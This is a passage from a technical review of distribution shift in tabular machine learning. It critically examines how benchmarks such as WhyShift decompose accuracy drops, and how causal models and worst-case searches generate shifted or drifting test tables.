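Liu and colleagues report that concept shift explains over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points, and over 60% of the drop in 70.2% of them. They don't say how many pairs this was, but both percentages would fit 47 (41 and 33 of them). Elsewhere they write that concept shift is the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. But their appendix shows that 169 is the number of all pairs in the seven settings. These can't all have had such large drops, since only 14 of California's 50 income pairs lost more than 5 points.

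The 80% probably comes from a different count. WhyShift has 22 settings, and a table of the pairs that lost more than 5 points adds up to 350 pairs, of which 280, or exactly 80%, are dominated by concept shift. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation, and one row of the table must be misprinted, because it lists 31 pairs for a source with only 13 targets. For the seven settings, 87.2% is the figure to cite, although Namkoong repeats the 80% in the slides.

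In the same table, how often concept shift dominates depends heavily on the data. It dominates in 255 of the 283 census pairs between states (90%), but in only 12 of 25 accident pairs when the misprinted row is left out, and in none of the four pairs that compare different years. The table is therefore good evidence that large drops between American states usually involve concept shift, but much weaker evidence about tabular data in general. It also leaves out pairs with small drops.

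Boosted trees and random forests did well in six of the seven illustrated pairs, but their accuracy fell as much as other methods' did. The ranking of methods changed considerably from pair to pair. Methods for unbalanced data and for fairness did about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on. DRO did well on some pairs and badly on others, and improved when the researchers chose its settings using target data.

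A November 2024 revision of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 60,000 configurations on five datasets. It again finds that concept shift is the most common kind and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. For DRO, the underlying model and settings mattered more than the shape or size of the ambiguity set.

### Relative regret

A drop in accuracy doesn't show how much better a model could have done in the target domain. Liu and colleagues measure this with relative regret:

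relative regret = (target error of the model trained on the source) / (lowest target error of any model of the same type) − 1.

If a model trained on A's data has an error of 36% at B, and a model trained for B would have an error of 24%, the relative regret is 50%. The finding that popular tabular datasets for comparing demographic groups contain little concept shift is based on this measure.

Relative regret and DISDE can disagree. Suppose the model in the age example predicts that no young person will return to hospital, and 10% of them return at A but 20% at B. The model's error for this group doubles, and DISDE assigns 5 points to the changed relationship. But "no return" is still the best guess for a young person at B, so retraining wouldn't reduce the error for this group, and the group contributes no regret.

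The move from California to Puerto Rico is the opposite case. In the income data, 41.1% of people in California earn at least $50,000, compared with 10.6% in Puerto Rico. A rule that predicts an income below $50,000 for everybody would be right for 89.4% of Puerto Ricans, while the XGBoost model from California is right for about 72%. If the test rows have the same share of people earning at least $50,000, the relative regret is above 160%. Some of this concept shift is a lower level of income, which a modeller could correct for with a few labelled rows.

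### Finding where the relationship changed

The relationship may change for some people and not for others. Liu and colleagues search for the regions of the input space where it changed most:

1. Train a domain classifier and calculate the DISDE weights.
2. Train one model on the weighted source rows and another on the weighted target rows, so that both describe the shared distribution.
3. Pool the rows and train a shallow decision tree to predict how far apart the two models' outputs are.
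4. Read off the branches of the tree where the predicted difference is large.

For California and Puerto Rico, the search identified college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. The researchers then added 250 Puerto Rico rows to 20,000 training rows from California, drawing the 250 either at random or from this group. The rows from the group raised test accuracy more. However, the search itself needs labelled target rows, and the researchers had 4,000 from Puerto Rico, so the approach reduces labelling by less than this comparison suggests. They also found that boosted trees easily overfitted small target samples during the search.

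The region also suggested a missing column. Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added a measure of English proficiency from the census. This reduced the XGBoost model's drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, but made no significant difference for South Dakota.

This doesn't establish that language explains the difference in incomes. People with limited English may earn less in California for many reasons, and a model that has learned this will predict lower incomes for most of Puerto Rico, where incomes are lower. Even with the new column, the model was right for about 80% of Puerto Ricans, compared with 89.4% for the rule that ignores every column.

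### Accuracy on the line

Studies of image models found that ID and OOD accuracy often lie close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line." If it holds, the best model on familiar data is also a good choice for new data. Gardner and colleagues found a strong correlation in TableShift and concluded that improving ID accuracy is likely to improve OOD accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern breaks down under concept shift, with an R² as low as 0.04.

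Part of the disagreement arises because TableShift reports a correlation and WhyShift reports R². For a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation, so TableShift's overall correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of 0.66, and an R² of 0.38 in WhyShift corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62.

A more important difference is that TableShift's correlation pools fifteen tasks, while WhyShift fits a separate line for each pair of domains. Consider three methods on two tasks (the numbers are invented):

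| Method | Easy task, ID | Easy task, OOD | Hard task, ID | Hard task, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 65% | 61% |
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 66% | 60% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% | 67% | 59% |

Within each task, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is −1, and the method with the best ID accuracy has the worst OOD accuracy. Across all six pairs of scores, the correlation is +0.99 because every method does better on the easy task.

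Task difficulty can't explain the strong correlations that Gardner found after averaging each method's accuracy over the tasks. But averaging cancels out a method's unusually good and bad results on particular tasks, so the average reflects its general quality. Both results can therefore hold. ID accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a default method for many future tasks, though it is a poor guide for choosing between models for a single target with strong concept shift.

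In WhyShift, more concept shift doesn't always mean a weaker correlation. Among the five illustrated pairs where concept shift dominates, the taxi pair has the largest share of it and the highest R², while the accident pair has the smallest share and the lowest R². A change in P(Y) may explain some of the weak correlations. For example, a model that predicts low incomes too often loses accuracy in California but gains it in Puerto Rico, where low incomes are more common.

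### Concept shift from a hidden cause

A cause missing from the table, such as whether a patient lives alone, can produce concept shift even though its effect is the same everywhere. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case of a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable U that affects both the inputs and the target. When the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change, so neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift describes the result.

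Suppose that the records contain the number of treatments each patient received but not how ill the patient was. One hospital has mild cases and another has severe ones:

| Hospital | Treatments | Patients who return |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 1, 2, 3 | 12%, 10%, 8% |
| Severe cases | 5, 6, 7 | 32%, 30%, 28% |

At both hospitals, each extra treatment lowers the return rate by 2 points. But a straight line through all six figures rises by 4 points per treatment, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens here because sicker patients receive more treatment and also return more often.

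Reddy and colleagues simulated a similar case with the directions swapped. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and methods designed for shift, including invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, behaved similarly. The model recovered the right direction when it also received a summary of each domain's inputs, such as their average. In the hospital example, the formula

return rate = 7 × (hospital's average number of treatments) − 2 × (patient's number of treatments)

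fits all six figures. It will work at a new hospital only if the average number of treatments there still reflects how ill the patients are. In the simulation, a recorded stand-in for the hidden variable helped more than the summary did.

Reddy and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions about the causal graph, that adding columns with information about the hidden cause reduces concept shift and increases covariate shift. This fits the effect of the English column in Puerto Rico. In their tests on eight TableShift tasks, XGBoost averaged 69.9% OOD accuracy with only the columns most likely to be causes of the target, and 77.0% with all columns. Extra columns can help for other reasons, so this gain is only weak evidence of hidden confounding. The paper's estimates of concept shift in these tasks can't be right, because most exceed one bit, the most information a yes-or-no target can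 contain.

DISDE can't distinguish a change in an unrecorded variable from a change in the rule that determines the outcome. If a bank's new applicants have less unrecorded wealth, or if the bank starts to forgive late payments, the effect appears in the relationship part of the decomposition. An analyst can add a candidate column and repeat the calculation. If the relationship part shrinks, the column accounts for some of the change or is a proxy for something that does.

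### When the two domains barely overlap

DISDE is invalid when the domains share no inputs, as with the two hospitals above, where no patient at one had the same number of treatments as a patient at the other. It becomes unreliable well before the overlap disappears. Suppose each domain in the age example has 1,000 labelled rows. With the 80/20 mix, the relationship part of 5 points has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the training data were 99% young and the target data 99% old, the shared distribution would still be half young and half old, but the calculation would depend on ten old people in the training data and ten young people in the target data. The standard error would then be about 10 points, even with a perfect domain classifier.

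Partial overlap can also produce a misleading label. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged up to 25, the relationship part was zero, but it described only that age group. Any change in the relationship among older people would have counted as "unfamiliar cases". They knew the age limit was the cause because they had imposed it. An analyst with real data couldn't rule out concept shift among older people, because the training data contain none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the domains cover different inputs, and proposes a replacement that is.

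Some benchmark splits remove the overlap. If a split holds out disabled people and disability remains among the inputs, no test row has a counterpart in the training data. The same is true of a temporal split if the date is an input. The analyst has to drop such columns before running DISDE, and the question then becomes whether the relationship differs between people who are alike in other ways. Forecasting is likely to be difficult for a similar reason. If the input is a window of several hundred past values, few windows from one period will closely resemble those from another.

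If the domain classifier is overconfident, the domains will seem to overlap less than they do. The *WhyShift* package, from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, runs both DISDE and the region search, and can plot a calibration curve for the classifier. The curve shows, for example, whether 70% of the rows with an estimated 70% probability of coming from the target do come from it.

DISDE also compares only two domains at a time and requires a loss averaged over cases. It can decompose a change in accuracy or squared error, but not a change in AUC or worst-group error.

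A designer can publish the overlap next to the three parts. When the samples from the two domains are the same size, one measure of overlap is twice the average weight of the training-domain rows. This equals 1 when the inputs have the same distribution in both domains and 0 when the domains share no inputs. It is 0.64 for the 80/20 example and 0.04 for the 99/1 version.

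## Generating shifted tables by changing a causal model

Even a careful diagnosis of two real domains leaves some doubt about what changed between them. A benchmark designer can avoid this doubt by fitting a structural causal model (SCM) to a real table, changing one of the model's mechanisms and generating new rows. The designer then knows exactly what changed and can repeat the test with shifts of many strengths, but the results are only as reliable as the SCM.

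### From a real table to a shifted one

The procedure has six steps:

1. Obtain a graph. Experts can draw one, or a causal discovery algorithm can propose one from the data. The PC algorithm, for example, links every pair of columns and then removes a link if the two columns are independent once some of the others are known. Data alone often can't settle which way an arrow points, so experts usually add constraints, such as that no column causes age.
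2. Fit a mechanism for each column, which predicts it from its direct causes and adds noise. A column without causes needs only a distribution.
3. Generate a table from the unchanged SCM, drawing causes before effects, and compare it with the real one.
4. Change one mechanism and leave the others alone.
5. Generate a shifted table in the same order, so that the change reaches everything downstream.
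6. Score the fixed classifier on both generated tables. The difference is the effect of the change.

Some robustness tests use a simpler method, altering one column of real test rows by adding random noise or shuffling its values between rows. If hospital A shuffled its patients' ages, an 80-year-old might be in hospital to give birth and a toddler might have smoked for thirty years. The overall distribution of ages would stay the same, but many rows would be impossible, and a model's score on them would be weak evidence of how it will perform at hospital B. Shuffling breaks all of a column's links to other columns at once, which few real events do. In an SCM, making the patients older also changes their diagnoses and medication to match.

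### A worked example

Suppose X₁ measures how frail a patient is, Y is the severity of an infection, and X₂ is a blood marker that rises with the infection:

X₁ := N₁
Y := X₁ + N₂
X₂ := bY + N₃

The noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and b = 1 in training. Frailty and the marker then each differ from the infection by noise of variance 1, so the best predictor is their average, 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. Its error is half of N₂ minus half of N₃, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Predicting with X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1.

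Now the hospital switches to a laboratory test that responds less to the infection, so b falls. The error of the trained predictor becomes

[(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1] / 4.

| b | Trained predictor | X₁ alone | Predictor retrained for this b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.38 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1 | 1.00 |

At b = 0.38, a weakening of 62%, the trained predictor has the same error as X₁ alone. If b falls further, the hospital would do better to ignore the marker. But most of the rise in error before that point is unavoidable, because the marker carries less information. At b = 0.5, even a retrained predictor has an error of 0.80, and the trained predictor's relative regret is only 9%, compared with 50% at b = 0.

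Raising the variance of X₁ from 1 to 4 harms neither predictor when b = 1, because their errors contain only the other two noise terms. If b were also changed to 0, the same increase would raise the trained predictor's error from 1.5 to 2.25.

Weakening the marker changes P(Y|X) even though frailty leads to infection as before. For a patient with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, the expected severity is 1 when b = 1, 0.8 when b = 0.5 and 0 when b = 0. An analyst using DISDE could find this concept shift and wrongly conclude that the disease had changed.

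### Which shift each change produces

A general rule explains the example. If the table contains every variable in the graph, then

P(Y|X) ∝ P(Y | causes of Y) × Π P(X_k | causes of X_k),

where the product covers only the columns that Y directly causes. The other mechanisms don't involve Y, so they cancel. P(Y|X) can therefore change only if the designer alters the mechanism of the target or of one of its direct effects.

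Barboza and colleagues classify drift by the part of the SCM that changes. The table combines their names with this rule.

| What changes | Name | P(X) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of a column without causes | Exogenous drift | Changes | Stays the same |
| Mechanism of a column that the target doesn't directly cause | Endogenous drift | Changes | Stays the same |
| Mechanism of a direct effect of the target | Endogenous drift | Usually changes | Changes |
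| Mechanism of the target | Target drift | Changes only if the target has effects in the table | Changes |
| Distribution of a hidden cause of both a column and the target | Confounder drift | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| An added or removed arrow | Structural drift | Depends on the arrow | Depends on the arrow |

If the target has no causes and every other column is its effect, altering the target's distribution produces label shift. In their summary, Barboza and colleagues list all endogenous drift as a change in P(Y|X). That can be right for a model that uses only some of the columns, but for a model that uses all of them, it is right only if the altered column is a direct effect of the target.

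Barboza and colleagues tested their categories on data from three hand-drawn graphs, using their generator CaDrift and a simple decision tree that kept learning as rows arrived. Target drift clearly lowered the tree's accuracy on two of the graphs. It had little effect on the third, where some columns were effects of the target, apparently because the tree could infer the target from them. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the arrow from the target to one of those columns. Columns that record effects of the target can therefore mask target drift in a benchmark and make a model fragile to changes in how the target affects them.

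Exogenous drift also raised their measure of change in P(Y|X), although the mechanisms had stayed the same. This is probably because they measured P(Y|X) with logistic regressions fitted before and after the drift. Such fits can change when only the distribution of the inputs changes, as with the straight line fitted to a cubic mechanism.

### Causal Parametric Drift Simulation

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, carry out the whole procedure on a real table. They call the fitted SCM a "digital twin" and give it mechanisms that a person can read and alter:

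| Column | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Number with causes | Weighted sum of the causes plus normal noise |
| Category with causes | Logistic regression with noise added before the final step; the most probable category becomes the value |
| Number without causes | Mixture of normal distributions |
| Category without causes | Random draw with the observed frequencies |

The unshifted output has to pass three checks. The first compares the covariances of the generated and real columns using the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which must be at most 0.08. The second compares the distribution of each generated column with that of the real one. The third requires a classifier trained on real rows to score about as well on generated rows as on held-out real ones.

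All three checks can pass even when an arrow in the causal graph points the wrong way. In the worked example, an SCM in which infection causes frailty would fit the training data equally well, so a designer also needs evidence about the graph.

To create a shift, Lafrance and colleagues multiply a coefficient β by a chosen factor:

β′ = (1 + δ)β.

A δ of −0.35 makes the link 35% weaker. They plot the classifier's score against δ to get a "robustness curve". They define the breaking point as the smallest change at which the score falls below a chosen limit. If the limit in the worked example were an error of 1, the breaking point would be −0.62.

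They first tried the method on LUCAS, a small synthetic dataset with a known graph. The PC algorithm recovered the graph exactly, the RMSEA was 0.015, and XGBoost's accuracy was 85.0% on held-out rows and 84.9% on generated rows. This is a useful check of the software, but LUCAS is much simpler than most real tables.

The approach assumes that the graph has no cycles and that the table omits no common cause of two columns. It also assumes that, given its direct causes, each column is independent of the columns it does not affect (the causal Markov condition), and that no two effects cancel exactly and make linked columns look independent (faithfulness). The mechanisms must be linear or, for categorical columns, linear before the final step. The classifier under test can be of any kind.

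### What the mental-health simulation found

The main experiment uses a survey by Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI) on mental health in technology workplaces. It has 22 input columns, and the target is whether a person has sought treatment. Lafrance and colleagues ran the PC algorithm under the constraints that nothing causes age, gender, self-employment or family history, and that treatment causes nothing. The fitted SCM had an RMSEA of 0.068. A random forest scored 81.1% on held-out answers and 80.2% on generated ones.

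In their "Self Help" scenario, employees still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but increasingly deal with it on their own. The researchers weakened the link from interference to treatment in twenty steps, up to 50%. Their limit was a precision of 0.7, where precision is the share of people predicted to have sought treatment who actually had. Random guessing would score about 0.5. These are some of the results for XGBoost, with 500 generated rows per step:

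| δ | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| −0.10 | 0.801 | 0.838 | 0.870 |
| −0.20 | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.837 |
| −0.30 | 0.644 | 0.789 | 0.802 |
| −0.40 | 0.662 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| −0.50 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.743 |

Recall is the share of treated people whom the classifier identifies. Lafrance and colleagues call it stable, based on a smoothed curve from another run, but here it falls by 10 points, about as much as precision.

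They put the breaking point at about −0.35 on the smoothed curve. Fifty repeated simulations gave an average of −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.21, and another part of the paper gives −0.28. The disagreement is mostly sampling noise. With 500 rows, precision has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and in the run above it first drops below 0.7 at −0.15 but is above 0.7 again at −0.35. Rows are easy to generate, and using a hundred times as many would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points. The interval would still not account for any error in the SCM, because the fifty simulations differed only in their random draws.

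Lafrance and colleagues conclude that XGBoost relies too heavily on the answer about interference. The experiment doesn't establish this, because weakening the link also makes treatment harder for any classifier to predict, as with the blood marker. A random forest had a similar breaking point, which fits that explanation. Training a new classifier on the shifted rows would show how much of the performance loss was avoidable.

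The simulation also doesn't quite match the scenario it is meant to represent. If employees with problems became less likely to seek treatment, fewer people should be in treatment. But the share in treatment shows no trend across the twenty steps, so people who reported less interference must have become more likely to seek it. A designer who wants fewer people in treatment has to check the overall rate and probably adjust the mechanism's intercept.

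Standard monitors for input drift did not reliably detect the shift. This was inevitable because treatment had no effects in the SCM's graph, so changing the treatment mechanism could not alter the inputs. In the worked example, by contrast, the marker's variance falls from 3 to 1 as b goes from 1 to 0, which a monitor could detect. The real survey may be closer to the worked example if treatment helps people work. Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't show whether treatment or work came first, but argue that the wording of the questions supports the direction of their arrow.

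The paper includes three other comparisons:

- **Feature importance.** The researchers weakened the links of the five most important columns, one at a time. Only interference had a breaking point within 50%. Its importance score was already six times that of the next column, so an ordinary importance ranking would have identified it too.
- **Shuffling.** Shuffling every answer about interference reduced precision to 0.545, compared with 0.688 for a 50% weakening. However, shuffling only half of the answers gave 0.701, which is almost the same as the weakening. The case for the causal method is that its rows are more plausible, and the scores alone don't show this.
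- **Other graphs.** Three alternative graphs, one with a deliberately implausible arrow, gave breaking points between −0.30 and −0.40. Each must still have contained the arrow from interference to treatment, so the comparison doesn't test the assumption that matters most.

### More flexible mechanisms in TabSCM

Linear mechanisms are easy to alter but can fit a real table poorly. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) fits a diffusion model to each numerical column that has causes. The diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a plausible value in small steps, guided by the values of the causes. For categorical columns, *TabSCM* uses boosted trees. A user can fix one column's value, and the program then regenerates every column it affects, directly or indirectly.

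Jacob and colleagues measured how often generators broke simple rules on census and housing data. TabSyn and TabDiff are diffusion models without a causal graph, while Causal-TGAN and DCM are earlier causal generators.

| Rows | Home outside California | Education level and its code disagree | Husband or wife has the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TabSCM | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
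| TabSyn | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| TabDiff | 8.6% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Causal-TGAN | 10.0% | 68.8% | 2.2% |
| DCM | 17.2% | 86.8% | 50.5% |

TabSCM does well, but the last two rows show that a causal graph doesn't prevent impossible combinations if the mechanisms are inaccurate. The diffusion models without a graph also produced few such combinations, so the main reason for a designer to prefer TabSCM is that it allows interventions.

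On a table of 252,000 loan applications, TabSCM matched individual columns and pairs of columns better than any other generator. But an XGBoost model trained on its rows had an AUC of only 0.591 on real applications, compared with 0.921 for one trained on real rows. No other generator's rows gave a higher AUC. An SCM that has lost most of the relationship with the target can't support a useful test of robustness, even if it matches the columns well.

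The graph can be wrong even when the fit is good. In TabSCM's graph for the California housing data, house value is one of the causes of a district's latitude. This may help to reproduce the data, since prices vary with location, but a designer who raised house values would also change the districts' latitudes. The choice of graph also affects the fit. On a table of telescope readings, different settings of one discovery algorithm gave correlation errors from 3% to 11%.

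TabSCM's mechanisms have no single coefficient that a designer can weaken by 35%, so they are better suited to setting variables to fixed values than to drawing a robustness curve. Jacob and colleagues use interventions to explain predictions and don't test classifiers under shift.

### Searching for the worst plausible shift

In the experiments above, the designer has to think of a harmful change before testing it. The designer can instead set limits on what may change and search for the worst case within those limits.

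Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, create shifted tables without generating new rows. The analyst chooses variables Z whose distribution must stay the same, variables W whose distribution given Z may change, and a fraction f of the data to keep. The method then finds the subset with the highest expected loss that keeps a fraction f of the data at every value of Z. For example, if Z contains demographics and disease and W records whether a doctor ordered a test, the method changes how often each kind of patient is tested while keeping the mix of demographics and disease the same.

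They applied this to a sepsis model trained on emergency visits at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. Doctors at a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's data also had a testing rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on that subset was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital.

Few methods of this kind have been checked against a real shift in this way, but this check covers only one pair of hospitals. The estimate is for the worst pattern of testing at that rate, so a hospital with the same rate but a different pattern could have had much better results. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because only 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis.

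In the worst cases the search found, test orders had a weaker correlation with sepsis, which suggests that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively. Like any method that reweights existing rows, the search can't cover situations missing from the data. For example, it can't use emergency records to estimate how a model would do in intensive care.

The fraction f is hard to choose. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. For any f below 27%, the worst case contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who weren't, which would not happen in a real hospital.

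Thams and colleagues limit the change in the mechanism instead. They add δ to the log-odds of ordering a test and restrict its size. Adding 2 raises the testing rate for healthy patients from 27% to 73%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 5%. The analyst can set separate limits for healthy and sick patients, and needs to model only the mechanism that changes. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic:

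loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gδ + ½hδ².

The slope g is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients with the same values for the causes of the ordering decision. A similar calculation gives h. Both need only the original data, and a computer can quickly find the worst δ even when many mechanisms change at once.

The quadratic is exact in the worked example, where the trained predictor's error is 0.5 + 0.5w + 0.5w² and w = 1 − b is the weakening of the marker. A 30% weakening raises the error from 0.50 to 0.70, but a 30% strengthening lowers it to 0.40, so the direction of a change can matter as much as its size. Thams and colleagues found the same in their simulation of testing, where a small increase in testing slightly improved the model and a decrease harmed it.

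Their main experiment uses generated photographs of faces, but the shifts are in a table of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick. With 31 adjustable parameters, the quadratic search found shifts that lowered the average accuracy of a gender classifier from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search that reweighted the rows directly lowered it only to 88.9% and took about 200 times as long. That search also overestimated the drop, predicting an accuracy of 82.1%, because it favoured shifts whose estimated effects were exaggerated by chance.

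A worst-case score covers only the changes that the analyst allowed. For example, a model that passes a search over testing policies could still fail when the laboratory replaces its equipment.

### Putting different shifts on one scale

A 35% weakening of a link and a doubling of a class's share have no common unit. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, measure the strength of a shift by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution p₀ and a shifted one p, this is

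KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p log(p/p₀),

which is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

TAFFY is a tabular foundation model, and half of its synthetic training tables combine rows from two to four related environments. The aim differs from that of Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which trains on mechanisms that evolve in order over time. Li and colleagues use the shifts for training, but a designer can create test data in the same way:

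1. Generate a pool of rows from the unchanged SCM.
2. Give each row a score s. For label shift, s is a random number for each class. For covariate shift, it is higher for rows closer to a random point among the features.
3. Weight each row by exp(τs), and adjust τ until the KL divergence is 0.1 nats.
4. Draw rows with these weights.

A divergence of 0.1 nats turns a 50/50 split between two classes into about 72/28, since 0.72 ln(0.72/0.5) + 0.28 ln(0.28/0.5) = 0.10. It raises the share of a rare class from 10% to about 26%. Li and colleagues call a divergence of 0.1 a mild shift. For comparison, the divergence between California and Puerto Rico in the share of high earners is 0.23, while the divergence in diabetes rates between the two populations in the diabetes study is only 0.01.

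TAFFY also intervenes on mechanisms, altering about 5% of the variables other than the target. It doesn't adjust these interventions to a fixed KL, so their strength depends on which variables it changes. In a simple SCM, a designer can calculate the KL of a changed mechanism directly. In the worked example, it is (1 − b)² for the marker and ½(v − 1 − ln v) when the variance of X₁ goes from 1 to v.

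| Change | KL (nats) | Error of the trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| b falls to 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| b falls to 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| b falls to 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 1.77 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Raising the variance to 4 produces twice the KL divergence of the weakening at which the trained predictor performs only as well as one using X₁ alone, yet it does not harm the trained predictor. KL measures how much a shift changes the data, not how much it harms a particular model. A benchmark designer can therefore shift each mechanism in turn by the same KL and compare the errors to find where the model is most fragile.

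## Generating drifting tables and time series from causal models

The shifted tables described so far come in pairs, one from before a change and one from after, and the order of rows within each table is meaningless. In data collected over time, successive observations resemble each other, effects can lag behind their causes, and a change may take weeks to complete. A generator for drifting data must reproduce both the causal graph and these features.

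### What time adds

Let A_t be the number of patients hospital A admits on day t and B_t the number of occupied beds:

A_t := 100 + U_t, where U_t := ρU_{t−1} + ε_t
B_t := 0.8B_{t−1} + A_t

The noise U_t is autoregressive, meaning it equals a fraction ρ of yesterday's noise plus a new random amount ε_t. If ρ is high, a busy day tends to follow a busy day. The second line contains a delayed effect, because 80% of yesterday's patients are still in bed today. On average, 500 beds are occupied.

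Suppose that average admissions suddenly rise from 100 to 110. The average number of occupied beds will eventually reach 550, but it is up by only 10 on the first day, 18 by the second and about 45 by the tenth. The data used to test a model in the first week will therefore differ from the data used a month later, even though only one mechanism changed and it changed overnight.

The strength of the memory is also hard to vary on its own. The variance of U_t is the variance of ε_t divided by 1 − ρ², so raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 makes admissions more than five times as variable. To change only the memory, a designer has to reduce the variance of ε_t to compensate.

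A change can follow one of four schedules. An abrupt change happens in one step. During a gradual change, each row comes from either the old or the new SCM. During an incremental change, the mechanism changes slightly at every step. In a recurrent change, an earlier SCM returns.

Gradual and incremental changes can have different effects even when they start and end with the same SCMs. In the earlier example of a blood marker that loses its link to an infection, the trained predictor's error is 0.5 before the change and 1.5 after it. Halfway through a gradual change, half the rows come from each SCM, so the average error is 1.0. Halfway through an incremental change, the link is at half its original strength in every row, and the error is 0.88.

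### Tables whose rows depend on earlier rows

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, introduced a generator that adds memory to an SCM in two places. A root variable, which has no causes in the graph, follows

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + αθ_t + N_t,
N_t = ρN_{t−1} + ε_t,

where θ_t is a fresh draw from a normal or uniform distribution. The first equation smooths the root variable by keeping most of its previous value. Every other numerical variable is a function of its causes in the same row plus autoregressive noise of the same kind. The functions include small neural networks, decision trees and linear regressions. For the target, the generator scatters labelled points among the possible values of its causes and usually gives each row the label of the nearest point.

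CaDrift creates drift by changing the distribution of a root variable, replacing a function or moving the labelled points. It can also swap two classes, which the researchers call a severe shift. To imitate events such as equipment failures, it can override one to three variables with random values in a chosen share of rows. Barboza and colleagues' later paper classifies drift by its causal origin. Its version of the generator also adds a sine wave to selected variables for seasonality and accepts a schedule that lists the type, start and length of each drift.

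The smoothing slows some changes that are scheduled as abrupt. The experiments use α = 0.05, so after a sudden change in the average of θ_t, the root variable covers 5% of the remaining distance to the new average with each row. It takes 14 rows to get halfway and 45 to cover 90%. CaDrift also has no delayed effects between columns, because one column's value doesn't enter another column's equation in a later row.

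The Ljung–Box test, which checks whether a series is correlated with its own past, detected such correlation in every feature and in the target when both kinds of memory were on. It detected the same in two real datasets, on electricity and weather, but not in the older generators SEA and Sine. The test is a useful check that the memory reaches the target, but it doesn't show whether the correlation is as strong as in real data.

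Barboza and colleagues generated eight streams, each with 2,500 to 100,000 rows and 5 to 100 successive distributions. Seven classifiers predicted each row's label and then learned from the true label. In a harder version, only half the rows had labels, and these arrived 100 rows late. The table gives average accuracy over the eight streams.

| Classifier | Immediate labels | Late and partial labels |
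|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| TabPFN, using recent rows | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| IncA-DES, an ensemble that selects locally accurate members | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| Leveraging bagging | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| LAST, a single tree with drift detectors | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| OAUE, an ensemble weighted by recent errors | 65.8% | 55.5% |
| Hoeffding tree, a single tree without drift detectors | 62.6% | 60.4% |

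When the relationship between inputs and target changed, accuracy usually fell and then recovered. The two covariate shifts in the small streams caused no visible drop, although such shifts affected the error in separate regression tests. LAST did much better than the Hoeffding tree, which suggests that detecting drift helps. In the later paper, however, adding a detector to a Hoeffding tree had mixed effects. With nonlinear mechanisms, the detector brought no apparent advantage, and its alarms seemed to make the immediate drop in accuracy larger.

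TabPFN's results show a danger of testing on correlated rows. On a stream with ten classes, its accuracy was 86% when labels arrived immediately, while the next best method reached 67%. When labels arrived late and only for some rows, TabPFN's accuracy fell to 30%. This is probably because neighbouring rows are similar, so a model that has seen the previous row's label can often reuse it. A baseline that always repeats the latest known label would test this explanation, but none of the seven methods does so. TabPFN also used the last 1,000 rows as context, while each distribution in the three smallest streams lasted only 500 rows, so much of the context was out of date.

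All seven classifiers keep receiving labels, so these scores measure adaptation. To measure a shift gap, a designer would train a model on the first distribution, freeze it, and score it on both later distributions and a separate run of the first distribution. A separate run is better than held-out rows from the same run because those rows may have near neighbours in the training data.

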